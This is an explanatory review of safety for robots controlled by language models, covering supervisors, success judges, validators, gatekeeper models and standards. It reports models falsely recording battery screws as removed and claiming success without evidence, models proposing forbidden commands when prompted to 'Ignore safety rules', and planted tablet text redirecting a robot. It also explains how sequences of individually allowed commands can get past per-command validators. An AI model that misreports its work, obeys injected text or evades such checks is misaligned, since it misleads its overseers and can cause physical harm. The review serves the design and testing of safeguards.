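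Wu and colleagues separately tested VLASH on T-shirt folding. It succeeded in 28 of 30 trials, while plain overlap succeeded in 19. Legato, a method that learns to continue smoothly from one movement to the next, succeeded in 29. The lowest-scoring method succeeded in 18, even though it computed new movements three times a second, more often than VLASH or Legato. Frequent updates alone therefore aren't enough for a high success rate. Each method ran at its own best settings, so the test compared whole setups.

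VLASH predicts where the robot will be, but not where anything else in the room will be. If a child moves the mug, the robot can't detect the change until the next image. Roshni Lulla of the Institute for Humane Robotics, who wasn't involved in the research, told Live Science that it was unclear whether faster reactions make a robot safer, and wanted tests with a person in the room.

### Letting a language model overrule the VLA

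If the VLA has chosen the wrong target, such as the blue mug, faster reactions only make it follow that target more closely. A language model that interprets the request correctly might detect the mistake and intervene.

Berman and colleagues tested this with MolmoAct on LIBERO's 40 tasks, with 200 trials per model. MolmoAct proposed each small arm motion as seven numbers, which a language model could accept, edit or replace. The language model could also give MolmoAct instructions.

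MolmoAct did worse under the supervision of every language model tested than it did alone. With the best supervisors, it came fairly close to its unsupervised performance, but with earlier models it lost most of its ability. Claude Mythos Preview had been the best at controlling the arm directly, but it was a worse supervisor than Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 because it too often replaced motions that would have worked.

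The researchers then made three new tasks in LIBERO scenes that MolmoAct had failed every time in baseline trials. Supervision helped a little on these tasks. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 did better than MolmoAct alone, and Mythos Preview was the only model to complete a substantial share of the tasks. Its readiness to override MolmoAct, which may have hurt its results on the familiar tasks, may have helped it here. Each model had only 36 trials, so the ranking is uncertain.

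To find out why supervision lowered success, Berman and colleagues measured how often each model followed the VLA. A step counted as followed only if the language model passed on all seven numbers unchanged, so moving the target by a millimetre counted the same as sending the arm in the opposite direction.

This *follow rate* doesn't show whether the supervisor had good judgment. If MolmoAct's proposals are right 90% of the time, a supervisor that replaces only the wrong 10% has the same follow rate as one that replaces 10% at random. Comparing a model's follow rates on familiar and new tasks is more informative. Opus 4 and 4.1 followed MolmoAct about equally often on both, although MolmoAct was competent only on the familiar ones. Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 followed it much less on the new tasks, so they apparently recognised that something was wrong, even when they couldn't fix it. A fuller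 test would also count how many wrong proposals a supervisor changed and how many of its changes helped.

GPT-6 Astra's corrections to π0.5 in Galbot's later tests suggest that newer models may be better at this. If a VLA already does a job well, a sensible default is to let it finish each short movement, with the supervisor stepping in only for a specific reason, such as the wrong object or no progress. Reviewing every motion also means waiting for the language model each time.

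### Five screws recorded as removed

Supervision also includes deciding when the work is finished. *RAPID* (Allen, Conway and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly this can go wrong with a robot that takes apart electric-car batteries. Its arm hangs from a frame over the battery and carries a motorised tool for removing screws and nuts. A language model commands the robot and updates a written inventory of the parts.

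In the main test, 5 of the 68 parts on the battery's top cover were still in place. The researchers asked the model to remove all the remaining parts. It had to find them in the inventory, have the robot remove each one, and mark it as removed.

The experiment compared two interfaces. In one, the model connected through MCP to a server that listed 39 general robot services and had to find the right one. The other provided a ready-made removal tool with a clear description. Both had the same tools for looking up parts in the inventory. Three models each had ten trials per interface on the real robot.

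| Model | Failures with generic interface | What happened | Failures with explicit tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 7 of 10 | None or one of the five screws removed, all five recorded | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 4 of 10 | None removed, all five recorded | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 of 10 | All five removed, none recorded correctly | 0 of 10 |

Of the 13 failures with the generic interface, 11 were false successes. Someone who trusted the inventory would have expected a loose cover and found it still screwed down, which could be dangerous on an 800-volt battery. The two GPT-4o-mini failures recorded removed screws as still in place, which would probably waste time because the robot would go back for them.

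A simpler test had a similar result. When asked to move the robot 0.2 metres, the models failed in 7 of 60 trials with the generic interface and in none with the explicit tool. In the failed trials, they typically concluded that the task was complete, sometimes without trying to move.

Allen and colleagues attribute the improvement to an interface that restricts what the model can do and lets the inventory change only after the robot has confirmed the removal. The experiment can't separate these two effects, because the explicit tool also spared the model a search through 39 services. The models were also small. Zero failures in 30 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%.

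Confirmation should also depend on the result, since a robot can finish its motion without removing the fastener. In separate tests, the robot removed 97% of fasteners when a person had taught it each position, but only 57% when it relied on a single look with its camera. If a tool returned "removed" whenever it finished its motion, the record would be false for 43% of fasteners in the camera tests. Allen and colleagues suggest measuring the electric current in the nut-runner to detect whether it has gripped the screw.

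### A receipt is not a result

HODAgent distinguishes a *receipt*, which confirms that the robot's software has handled a command, from evidence of completion. That evidence has to come afterwards, from new images or the robot's measured state. If it is missing, HODAgent's planner is supposed to keep the task open and propose another step.

Chen and colleagues applied the same rule when they graded a real humanoid. They required a recording of the sound for speech, and video and robot state for motion. The robot passed 92% of trials of single abilities, such as turning or waving, and 72% of trials that combined several. When someone corrected it during a movement, it passed 6 of 10 trials. Some failures happened because the robot lost track of what it had already done or miscounted repeated actions, which is a reason to keep the count in software instead of leaving it to the model. These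 rates are for the whole system, so they don't show how many false successes the review step prevents.

Models often report success without any evidence. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, built a test called VIGIL in which models act in simulated homes, see only through a first-person camera and must end with a report on the task. The test scores the state of the home and the report separately. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B put the home in the right state about equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of episodes. But Doubao also reported correctly in 37.1% of episodes, compared with only 17.4% for InternVL, which often kept wandering after reaching the goal and never sent a report.

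Other models reported success too soon, with GPT-5.4 making false reports in 54.0% of episodes and Claude Sonnet 4 in 69.9%. For each of the ten models that the researchers examined most closely, between 65% and 88% of false claims of success came when the model had made no progress, so a nearly finished task can't explain those claims. The models may have misjudged the scene or used the report to end the episode, and the test can't distinguish the two.

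Telling the models when an object was out of reach or their path was blocked helped some of them a lot. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score, the share of episodes it finished with both the right state and the right report, rose by 13.0 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 made far fewer false reports, but it more often sent no report, and its score rose by only 0.9 points. So feedback about movement doesn't reliably help a model recognize when it has finished. HODAgent's memory and task breakdown raised another model's score from 20.1% to 25.5% on most of the same test.

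### How well can a camera judge success?

One remedy is to have a second model check whether the robot succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such models on 2,197 recorded robot attempts from 14 sources. It scored them by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model recognises. Guessing would score 0.50 on this measure.

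The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. Judges did well when they only had to identify which object had moved, and much worse when success depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole. None scored above 0.60 on precise assembly. The researchers read the reasoning of only one judge, Gemma-4-31B-it, which came second. It tended to answer "success" when the picture was unclear, and its reasoning tended to be longer when it was wrong. The tests didn't include GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4, which may do better.

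A judge's score on familiar robots can be misleading. *Guardian* (2025) describes a model trained to detect failures, which recognised 91% of successful movements and 76% of failed ones in the paper's own tests. The average is 84%, but Navasardyan and colleagues measured 63% for Guardian across their sources. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports 95.2% balanced accuracy for another trained judge on the type of robot it had learned from. On unfamiliar labs and robots, that judge separated successes from failures no better than the base model it was built from. A builder should therefore test a judge on recordings from the robot it will check.

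When a judge checks a robot's reports of success, the share of failures it catches matters most. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) calls this *false-success recall*, measured on attempts that the system has already marked as successful. Overall accuracy can be misleading. If 95 of 100 attempts succeed, a judge that approves everything is 95% accurate but catches none of the failures.

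Even with the better figures from Guardian's own tests, the kitchen robot would make many false reports. Suppose it has to place four things on the table and succeeds with each 80% of the time. Out of 100 attempts, the judge approves about 73 of the 80 successes and 5 of the 20 failures, so about 6% of its approvals are wrong. If the errors are independent, when all four placements are approved, at least one has actually failed about 23% of the time.

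### Confirming that the table is clear

A builder can lower that figure by using evidence that doesn't come from the command itself. One procedure for the kitchen robot has six steps:

1. Before moving, write down what should be true afterwards and what must stay the same, and save a picture of the table.
2. Record "command accepted", "movement finished" and "result confirmed" as separate events.
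3. After each movement, get the arm out of the way and take a new picture, cropped to the place that matters.
4. Where contact matters, also use a different sensor, such as the gripper's width or the weight it is holding.
5. Give the judge the expected result and the new evidence, but not the robot's own report. Let it answer "can't tell", and treat that answer as unfinished.
6. Let software mark the item as done only when the check passes. When every item is done, check the whole table against the original request.

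The right evidence depends on the claim.

| Claim | What a receipt shows | Independent evidence | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot is holding the plate | The gripper closed | Gripper width, and a picture with the plate off the table | The grip may be about to slip |
| The plate is on the counter | The gripper opened | A new picture after the arm has moved away | The plate may be too close to the edge |
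| The coffee is untouched | No command named the blue mug | Pictures of the mug before and after | A spill may be hidden behind the mug |
| The table is clear | Four placements finished | A new picture of the whole table | A spoon may be under the newspaper |

Cropping is cheap and helps somewhat. Navasardyan and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash first mark the part of the scene needed to judge the result, then judge a picture of just that part. Its average score rose by 2.3 percentage points, though it fell on some sources. A vote among the three best judges scored 0.78, against 0.76 for the best single judge in that comparison, and cost about three times as much. Using several models to judge the same unclear picture doesn't help much, so adding a second sensor is probably better. FailBench's judges received only images and instructions, so its results don't show how much a force reading would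 help.

The checks also take time. At 5 to 15 seconds per answer, checking a grasp and a placement for each of four objects adds 40 to 120 seconds. A small judge model running on the robot could be faster, and a gripper reading needs no language model.

Guardian also raised false alarms, rejecting 9% of successful movements. At that rate, it would wrongly reject at least one of four good placements about 31% of the time. If the robot then tries again, it may knock over a plate that was fine. It should look again from another angle before it moves anything, and if it still can't tell whether the placement succeeded, it should ask the person. Requiring two independent checks to pass would cut missed failures from 24% to about 6%, but raise false alarms on each good movement from 9% to 17%.

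None of these checks can correct a wrong goal. If the robot mistook the white mug for "my coffee", each picture will still confirm that the blue mug reached the sink as planned.

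## Setting limits outside the reasoning layer

Some mistakes can't be undone, so checking for them afterwards is too late. A picture of coffee on the floor, for example, only confirms the spill. A validator can block the command before the arm moves.

Separating reasoning from movement makes a validator easy to build, because every command has to cross the interface between the two layers. The validator can be a short program with fixed rules that don't depend on how the reasoning layer reached its decision. The limits stay the same even if the language model misunderstands the request or a guest persuades it to disregard its instructions.

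| Limit on | Example in the kitchen | What the limit can't judge |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The arm moves slowly near the table | Whether it is carrying the right mug |
| Force | The gripper never squeezes hard enough to crack a glass | Whether the person wants the glass moved |
| Place | The robot stays in the kitchen | Whether the plates belong on this counter |
| Permitted actions | The robot may pick up and put down, but not turn on the hob | Whether a permitted action fits this request |

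A controller can still cap speed and force, or stop the arm at a boundary, when a single model handles both reasoning and movement. Restricting which actions are permitted is harder, because a single model doesn't output a readable command that a program could refuse.

### ROSClaw's four-part contract

Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *ROSClaw*, built a boundary of this kind and used it to compare language models. Their system, described in March 2026, connects OpenClaw, an open-source platform for running language-model agents, to ROS 2, a software framework that many robots share. They write the boundary as a contract with four parts:

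$$\mathcal{C} = \langle \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{O}, \mathcal{V}, \mathcal{L} \rangle$$

$\mathcal{A}$ is the list of tools the model can call, with the type of each argument. $\mathcal{O}$ puts sensor readings into a standard format, $\mathcal{V}$ is the validator and $\mathcal{L}$ is the log. At each step $t$ the model receives an observation and proposes a tool call $u_t$. The validator then works out

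$$(d_t, r_t) = \mathcal{V}(u_t;\, \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{M}),$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the safety policy, $\mathcal{M}$ describes what this robot can do, $d_t$ is either "allow" or "block", and $r_t$ is the reason. After a block, the model gets the reason and can propose something else. The log keeps blocked proposals along with the rest, so a builder can later find out what the model tried to do as well as what the robot did.

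On a small wheeled robot, the policy capped speed at 1 metre per second and turning at 1.5 radians per second. It allowed driving commands, navigation goals and sensor readings. It blocked everything else, including changes to the robot's settings, because a model might otherwise exceed the speed cap through another channel.

The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick through this interface on three robots: the wheeled TurtleBot3, the four-legged Unitree Go2 and the humanoid Unitree G1. The full set had 40 tasks, and each model had ten trials per task. Twenty tasks had a definite right answer, such as "Patrol between three waypoints". Ten were open-ended, and ten were meant to provoke the model into breaking its limits, for example with "Ignore safety rules". Only the TurtleBot3 ran all 40 tasks, while the other two robots ran the provocative prompts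 and the definite-answer tasks that suited their bodies.

| Completion of definite tasks | Claude | GPT | Gemini | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, 20 tasks | 86.5% | 82.3% | 79.0% | 66.8% |
| Four-legged robot, 14 tasks | 83.0% | 79.5% | 75.5% | 61.5% |
| Humanoid, 10 tasks | 76.5% | 73.0% | 68.0% | 54.0% |

On the wheeled robot, the models did well on direct commands like "Move forward 1 m" (84% to 98%) and worse on tasks with several steps (46% to 74%). The robot drove accurately with all four models, so the differences came from planning and from how the models used the tools. Llama, for instance, often entered something other than a number in a speed field.

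### Four readings of "shake and bake"

"Shake and bake" is an American expression that can mean "hurry up" or "get ready and go". Given that command, Claude had the wheeled robot twist from side to side and then drive forward. GPT-5.2 rocked it gently back and forth four times, Gemini sent it along a spiral, and Llama drove it straight ahead for one second.

The validator allowed all four, because none broke a speed limit or used a forbidden tool. It could not compare the movement with what the person meant. Two people rated the responses to the open-ended commands without knowing which model was running. They judged 72% of Claude's responses coherent and appropriate, compared with 65% of GPT-5.2's, 58% of Gemini's and 38% of Llama's. A builder who swaps the reasoning layer but keeps the same limits should therefore expect the same command to produce different behaviour.

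### How often the models proposed a forbidden command

The result was clearer for the provocative prompts. The table gives the share that led a model to propose at least one command the validator blocked.

| Model | Wheeled | Four-legged | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9% | 12% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31% | 34% | 38% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43% | 48% | 54% |

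No forbidden command reached a motor, but Cardenas and colleagues identified forbidden proposals by looking for blocks in the log. If a model had proposed something dangerous that the policy didn't mention, the log would have recorded an ordinary allowed command. The result shows that the validator enforced its rules, but not whether they were the right rules.

The limits didn't cover much. The validator checked speed and permitted interfaces, and an optional laser guard could block forward motion within 35 cm of an obstacle, but the validator didn't otherwise prevent collisions. The speed cap applied only to direct driving commands. When a model sent a navigation goal instead, the robot's navigation software chose the speed.

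Telling the model its limits seemed to reduce forbidden proposals. In a separate comparison, the researchers ran GPT-5.2 through ROSClaw and through ROSA, a similar framework from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, with and without the numerical limits in the model's instructions. The validator enforced the same limits throughout. With the limits included, the share of provocative prompts that led to a forbidden proposal fell from 12% to 9% in ROSClaw and from 22% to 14% in ROSA. Each figure comes from 100 trials, so either drop could be chance, but adding the limits to the instructions takes almost no effort.

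A model that keeps proposing blocked commands also gets nothing done. Llama reissued a blocked command unchanged in 31% of its failures, and ROSClaw had no rule to stop it from doing so. Builders should add a rule that makes the robot stop trying after a few blocks and ask the person.

The researchers tested the versions in use in early 2026, and newer models may behave quite differently, so the ranking is probably already out of date. The spread between models will probably last longer, which is a good reason to keep the limits in software that doesn't change when the model does.

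### What AEROS's perfect score covers

*AEROS* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) separates the rules from both the planner and the skills. Skills come in installable packages, and each package declares what it needs to use, but only a separate policy engine can grant permission. The same software could therefore allow a vegetable-cutting skill in a restaurant kitchen and block it in a nursery.

Before each skill runs, the engine checks the operator's overrides, the package's permissions, and the skill's risk level and the hardware it uses. The researchers sent it valid requests and invalid ones, such as requests for a forbidden knife, a skill from the wrong package, or a skill that didn't exist. In 1,800 checks, the engine blocked every invalid request and allowed every valid one.

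Those 1,800 checks were 18 kinds of request repeated 100 times. The engine follows fixed rules, so it gives the same answer each time a request is repeated, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the 100% follows from how they built it. The test confirms that the program works as written, but it doesn't show how the program handles requests its designers didn't think of.

The experiments also ran entirely in simulation, with a rule-following planner and no language model, so they didn't test the engine against a language model's attempts to bypass it. When the researchers switched the engine off, the robot still completed all its ordinary tasks. A safety check shouldn't affect tasks that give it nothing to block, so the 100% task success they report elsewhere isn't evidence that the check works.

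### Gemini Robotics ER 2 and the person in the way

A fixed rule can't detect that a phone shouldn't go into a bowl of water. The opposite approach is to have the reasoning layer judge safety, since it already receives the images and the request.

Hansen and Xu report that Google's reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, halted a humanoid when a person came near and resumed work only once the area was clear. The model decides when to stop and calls a tool that stops the robot. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the technical report on the previous generation, describes the same division and lists low-level systems, such as collision avoidance, that the models can trigger when needed. Unless such a system also runs by itself, it works only if the model triggers it.

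Google introduced the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark along with ER 2. According to Parada, it measures whether a reasoning layer refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when uncertain. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* adds that the benchmark covers payload and reach limits and decisions about whether to stop or continue, but doesn't include faults timed to occur at a set point or disturbances during the task. In the kitchen, it would test whether the model identifies a full casserole dish as too heavy for the arm, but not what happens when a child grabs the dish halfway to the counter.

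Google put its ASIMOV-Agentic scores in a separate safety report. The scores it published at the launch come from two other tests. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), a software company's blog post, gives those scores.

| Model | Following safety instructions | Detecting people within 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
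| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

ER 1.6, which ER 2 replaced after only about three months, did worse on both tests than general models with no special robot training. On an earlier version of the benchmark, the models available at the time did even worse. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, reports that every leading model in 2025 had a violation rate of at least 30% when it had to consider the robot's physical limits, the physics and the images together.

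The newer scores are a large improvement, but Utomo notes that ER 2's streaming version accepts at most one image per second. At a walking pace of 1.6 metres per second, someone could go from a safe distance to touching the arm between two images. A laser scanner wired to the motor layer would react much faster and wouldn't need to identify the obstacle as a person.

Google DeepMind warns in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, written for the 1.5 models, that stopping for people "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". In the newer model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), it tells users not to use the models for safety-critical work.

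### A second model as gatekeeper

Judgement can also happen outside the reasoning layer. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts a second AI model, which receives the camera images, between the planner and the robot. This model has three gates. The task gate reviews the request before planning begins. The action gate reviews each proposed movement or skill. The commit gate pauses a long skill just before the gripper opens or the robot pours, because both are hard to undo.

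Each gate gets a safety score $s$ between 0 and 1 from the second model and allows the action only if $s$ is above a threshold. In one task, a laptop lay between a cup of water and its coaster. The action gate rejected a path straight over the laptop, and the planner then chose a path around the laptop. A speed limit or a collision check would have allowed the first path, because the cup would have touched nothing.

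To test the gates, the researchers built RoboRisk, which has 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a real robot arm. The tasks include dangerous requests, hazards along the way, surprises such as a cat jumping into the laundry basket, written instructions planted in the scene, and requests that are dangerous only because of something earlier. Near misses, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand, count as harm.

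| Planner | Harm in simulation, without and with LEASH | Safe success in simulation, without and with | Harmful runs on the real arm, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% → 0% | 79.0% → 80.8% | 2 → 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% → 1.4% | 72.1% → 78.6% | 5 → 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% → 5.8% | 75.0% → 79.7% | 2 → 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% → 12.7% | 23.2% → 51.1% | Not tested |
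| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 3 → 0 of 13 |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | Not tested | 10 → 5 of 13 |

This is the best evidence so far that an outside check can catch hazards that depend on what objects are. For Astra and Sol, the gates added only about four seconds to a four-minute run and cost only half a cent, because the second model returns just a score. A general language model in the same role took about 20 seconds per check.

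Seeing no harm in 13 runs on the real arm is compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 20%. LEASH also gives the planner the same written safety policy as the gates, so the effect of the gates is hard to isolate. Based on the logs, both appear to matter. In simulation, the task gate blocked about half of the unsafe goals, and the planner refused the rest. These results don't show how well the gates would work with a planner that ignored the policy, though Luna's remaining 12.7% is a hint.

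The robot can also be too cautious to be useful. Astra, Sol, Opus 5.5 and Argon each succeeded safely on 11 of the 13 real tasks with LEASH. All four did not do so on the same two tasks, which were moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing someone a small knife. Astra and Sol rarely declined such tasks in simulation. A commercial robot-control service called the Dream API, tested on a different set of simulated tasks, caused no harm but succeeded in only 28.2% of runs.

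### A simple controller underneath

Blocking a command does not determine what the robot should do next. A wheeled robot can stand still while the model generates a better one, but a humanoid in mid-step needs a new command immediately.

Control engineers met this problem long before language models. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex controller that performs well with a simple one that engineers can analyse thoroughly. The complex controller runs as long as the simple one could still rescue the system. Let $x$ be the robot's current state, $f(x,u)$ the state that command $u$ would lead to, and $R$ the set of states from which the simple controller can always reach safety. Then the command that goes to the motors is

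$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{complex}} & \text{if } f(x, u_{\text{complex}}) \in R, \\ u_{\text{simple}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Sha's best-known example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747.

Suppose a kitchen robot drives at 1 metre per second, brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and checks its path every tenth of a second. It travels 10 cm before the next check and 25 cm while braking, so the simple controller has to take over when an obstacle is still 35 cm away. ROSClaw's optional laser guard also uses 35 cm, which would be just enough for this robot but too little for one with weaker brakes or a heavier load.

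Simplex does not rely on the reasoning layer being correct. It does need a good model of the robot's physics, which is available for braking but much harder to get for a wet plate in a gripper. Simplex keeps the robot physically safe, but it doesn't check whether the robot does the errand correctly, because there is no set $R$ for "the person still has their coffee".

An emergency stop is the last resort. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, allows either cutting the power at once or bringing the machine to a controlled halt and then cutting the power. A stop command sent as an ordinary software message isn't enough, because it can fail along with the software. When the power is cut, a fixed arm with brakes holds still, but a humanoid falls over, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. ISO, the international standards body, has started work on a separate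 standard (ISO 25785-1) for robots that must keep balancing. Someone also has to be close enough to press the button, which is why European machinery law treats emergency stops only as a backup to other protection.

### Standards and the EU's new machinery rules

Safety standards rate a protective function by how rarely it fails. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), the paper behind the earlier ASIMOV tests, names IEC 61508 and ISO 13849-1 as the standards AI systems would eventually have to meet. ISO 13849-1 has five performance levels, a to e. Level d, which is common for industrial robots, means less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

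A reasoning layer with a high benchmark score can still fall far short of this requirement. Suppose a person comes within reach of the robot once an hour, and the reasoning layer misses one approach in a hundred. It would then fail dangerously once every hundred hours, ten thousand times as often as level d allows. The comparison is rough because a test on selected scenes doesn't measure failures per hour, but better prompting won't close a gap that large.

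The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. The new edition states the requirements for safety functions more explicitly and incorporates earlier guidance on people and robots sharing a workspace. A robot clearing someone's breakfast table is closer to the service robots covered by ISO 13482. These standards were written for hazards like crushing and collision, so a robot could meet them in full and still do something dangerous, such as pouring milk into a power strip.

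In the EU, Regulation 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Under the regulation, a control system that has "self-evolving behaviour or logic" and works with some autonomy must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space". People must be able to correct such a machine at all times, and the manufacturer must make it possible to record data on safety-related decisions made by software that performs a safety function. Limits on where a robot may operate and what it may do are an obvious way to meet the first requirement, and a log like ROSClaw's would be a first step toward meeting the last.

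The regulation also requires an outside body to assess machine-learning systems that perform safety functions and have self-evolving behaviour. A language model whose weights stay fixed after training may not count as self-evolving. Either way, builders have a reason to give the safety function to a simple controller, because it is far easier to assess than a language model.

Even with all of this in place, someone still has to decide whether to approve a particular robot for a particular kitchen, and whether it may carry knives there. *ARC* similarly notes that ASIMOV-Agentic tests how a model behaves but doesn't certify the whole system or settle what a robot may do at a given site.

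### Safe commands that add up to harm

The main objection to validators is that they check commands one at a time. In *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that individually safe actions can combine into something unsafe, and that the same action can be harmless in one physical state and dangerous in another. They conclude that checking a command once, before it runs, can't be enough.

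In a kitchen, a robot can cause harm through a series of commands that are each allowed. For example, it could put a glass near the edge of the counter, then slide a plate onto the counter and push the glass off. It can defeat the person's purpose in the same way, since "go to the table", "pick up the blue mug", "go to the counter" and "put it down" are the kinds of commands it needs for the other dishes. ROSClaw's validator would pass both sequences because its formula includes the current command, the policy and the robot's abilities, but not what happened before.

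RoboRisk comes closest to testing the objection. In one of its sequences, the robot moves a pan that is being heated, and the person then says "Put the pan in my hands." In another, someone mentions a pear allergy, and Claude Opus 5.5 puts a pear on the plate in response to the next request. Even without LEASH, Zhu and colleagues saw only two such failures among the models other than Luna and Grok, the two weakest. Strong models can evidently remember one dangerous fact from one request to the next.

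That answers only part of the objection, because a single fact makes the later request dangerous in these tasks but not in the glass example. LEASH's task gate gets the earlier requests, but its action and commit gates get only the last five actions. Clearing four things from the table takes about 16 commands, so by the time the robot carries the third dish, those two gates have no record of where it put the first. The camera may still show the glass at the edge if nothing blocks the view.

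A validator can do better if it keeps its own record. For the kitchen robot, it could store where each object is and what the person said must not change, and check every command against that record as well as the general rules. Before the robot starts, the reasoning layer would propose a list of objects it may move, such as "I'll take the plates, the glass and the white mug, and leave the blue one," and the person would confirm it. The validator would then block any command to pick up the blue mug, whatever the reasoning layer's justification.

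The person needs to confirm the list of protected objects because, if the reasoning layer writes it alone and mistakes the white mug for "my coffee", the validator will protect the wrong mug every time. Later changes to the list should also come from the person. Saying "I'm done with the coffee too" should unlock the blue mug, but a note on the table with the same words shouldn't. In one RoboRisk simulation, text on a tablet screen was enough to make GPT-6.1 Sol pick up a knife when the person had asked for ketchup.

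A list of objects still doesn't stop the forearm from knocking over the blue mug, because no command in that movement names the mug. The motor layer needs a zone around the mug that the whole arm must stay out of, and a fresh picture to confirm that the mug is still in that zone.

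## Testing whether the whole system follows intent

Anyone deciding whether to accept the kitchen robot needs to know how often a spoken request leads to the outcome the speaker wanted. A task completion score alone can't measure that. If the test counts dishes on the counter, a robot that carries over two plates, the glass and the white mug scores four out of four, whether or not it also takes the coffee.

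*OntoPlan* (2026), a system that turns requests into formal plans, failed 17 of 150 tasks. It picked the wrong object or place in 13 of them and left out part of the goal in two. It produced no plan for one failed task, but its plans for the other 16 ran with every step's preconditions met, so a test that only checked whether the steps ran would have passed them.

A robot can also succeed by luck. In *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), language models steered a small wheeled robot that delivers butter indoors. One task required the model to split a long route into moves of at most four metres. Claude Opus 4.1 completed it in 60% of runs, but the researchers put this down to luck. The models kept choosing targets in a straight line, ignoring walls, and repeated failed moves happened to carry the robot around the corner.

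### Writing down the outcome first

Before the first trial, the tester should write down what the person wants to happen, including what must stay the same. For "Clear the table but leave my coffee", the list could be:

- Both plates, the glass and the white mug are on the counter, unbroken.
- The blue mug is upright in its old place with the coffee still in it.
- The newspaper hasn't moved, unless the robot asked and the person agreed.
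- The robot's final report matches what happened.

The person making the request should agree to the list of requirements, because a tester can misread a request too. *RoboQuest* (2026), a benchmark for robots that search and inspect, counts both side effects and unfinished goals as unmet requirements. If a tester does the same and passes a trial only when the robot meets every requirement, a robot that places four items correctly but spills a coffee fails.

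A test's success criteria can also be stricter than the person's intent. Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang (2026), in *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?*, ran GPT-6 Astra on 800 simulated trials and examined all 63 failures. In 23 of them, the task was to push a cube onto a target, and the model declared it done with the gripper still closed, although the benchmark requires an open gripper at the end. Someone who only wanted the cube moved might not care about the gripper, but they might mind that the robot was still holding a stick in 11 cases.

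Someone who didn't write the criteria should score the trials, and a second scorer can then check a sample. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a separate group rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real robot trials and changed the scores of five trials.

### Four records for each trial

A failed trial is much more useful if the tester can tell where it went wrong, which takes four separate records.

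| Record | Source | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Reading of the request | A goal the reasoning layer writes before its first command | "My coffee" means the white mug |
| Command sent | The log at the interface | "Pick up the mug", with two mugs on the table |
| Movement made | Video and the robot's measured state | The forearm knocks over the blue mug |
| Result reported | The robot's final message | "The table is clear", with a plate still on it |

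ROSClaw's log is a good template for the second record. According to Cardenas and colleagues, each entry contains the time, the observation, the proposed command, the decision to allow or block it, the reason and the outcome. It has no field for how the model understood the request, so a builder would have to add one. The model may also act on a different reading from the one it states, which is a reason to compare the first two records. A single model usually produces neither record, so the tester has to infer its reading from the movement.

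One mistake often causes several others, so *RoboQuest* traces each unmet requirement to the first error that the robot didn't later repair. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) also labels the original error, and its reviewers look at the three replanning attempts after each candidate error. To check the labels, three reviewers independently classified 30 failed trials without knowing the system's configuration, and their labels were consistent.

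### Multiplying the stages

Let $I$ mean that the robot reads the request correctly, $C$ that its commands convey that reading, $M$ that the movement produces the intended outcome, and $R$ that the report is true. The chance that everything goes right is

$$P(I, C, M, R) = P(I)\,P(C \mid I)\,P(M \mid I, C)\,P(R \mid I, C, M).$$

With invented figures for the kitchen robot, this gives

$$0.95 \times 0.98 \times 0.85 \times 0.95 \approx 0.75.$$

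Out of 1,000 requests, the robot interprets 950 correctly, sends the right commands for 931, produces the right outcome for 791 and reports 752 of those correctly. It therefore follows intent about 79% of the time. It reports 39 of the 791 right outcomes falsely, so all four stages succeed for only about 75% of requests. Improving the movement stage from 85% to 95% would raise that 75% to 84%, while perfect interpretation would raise it only to 79%.

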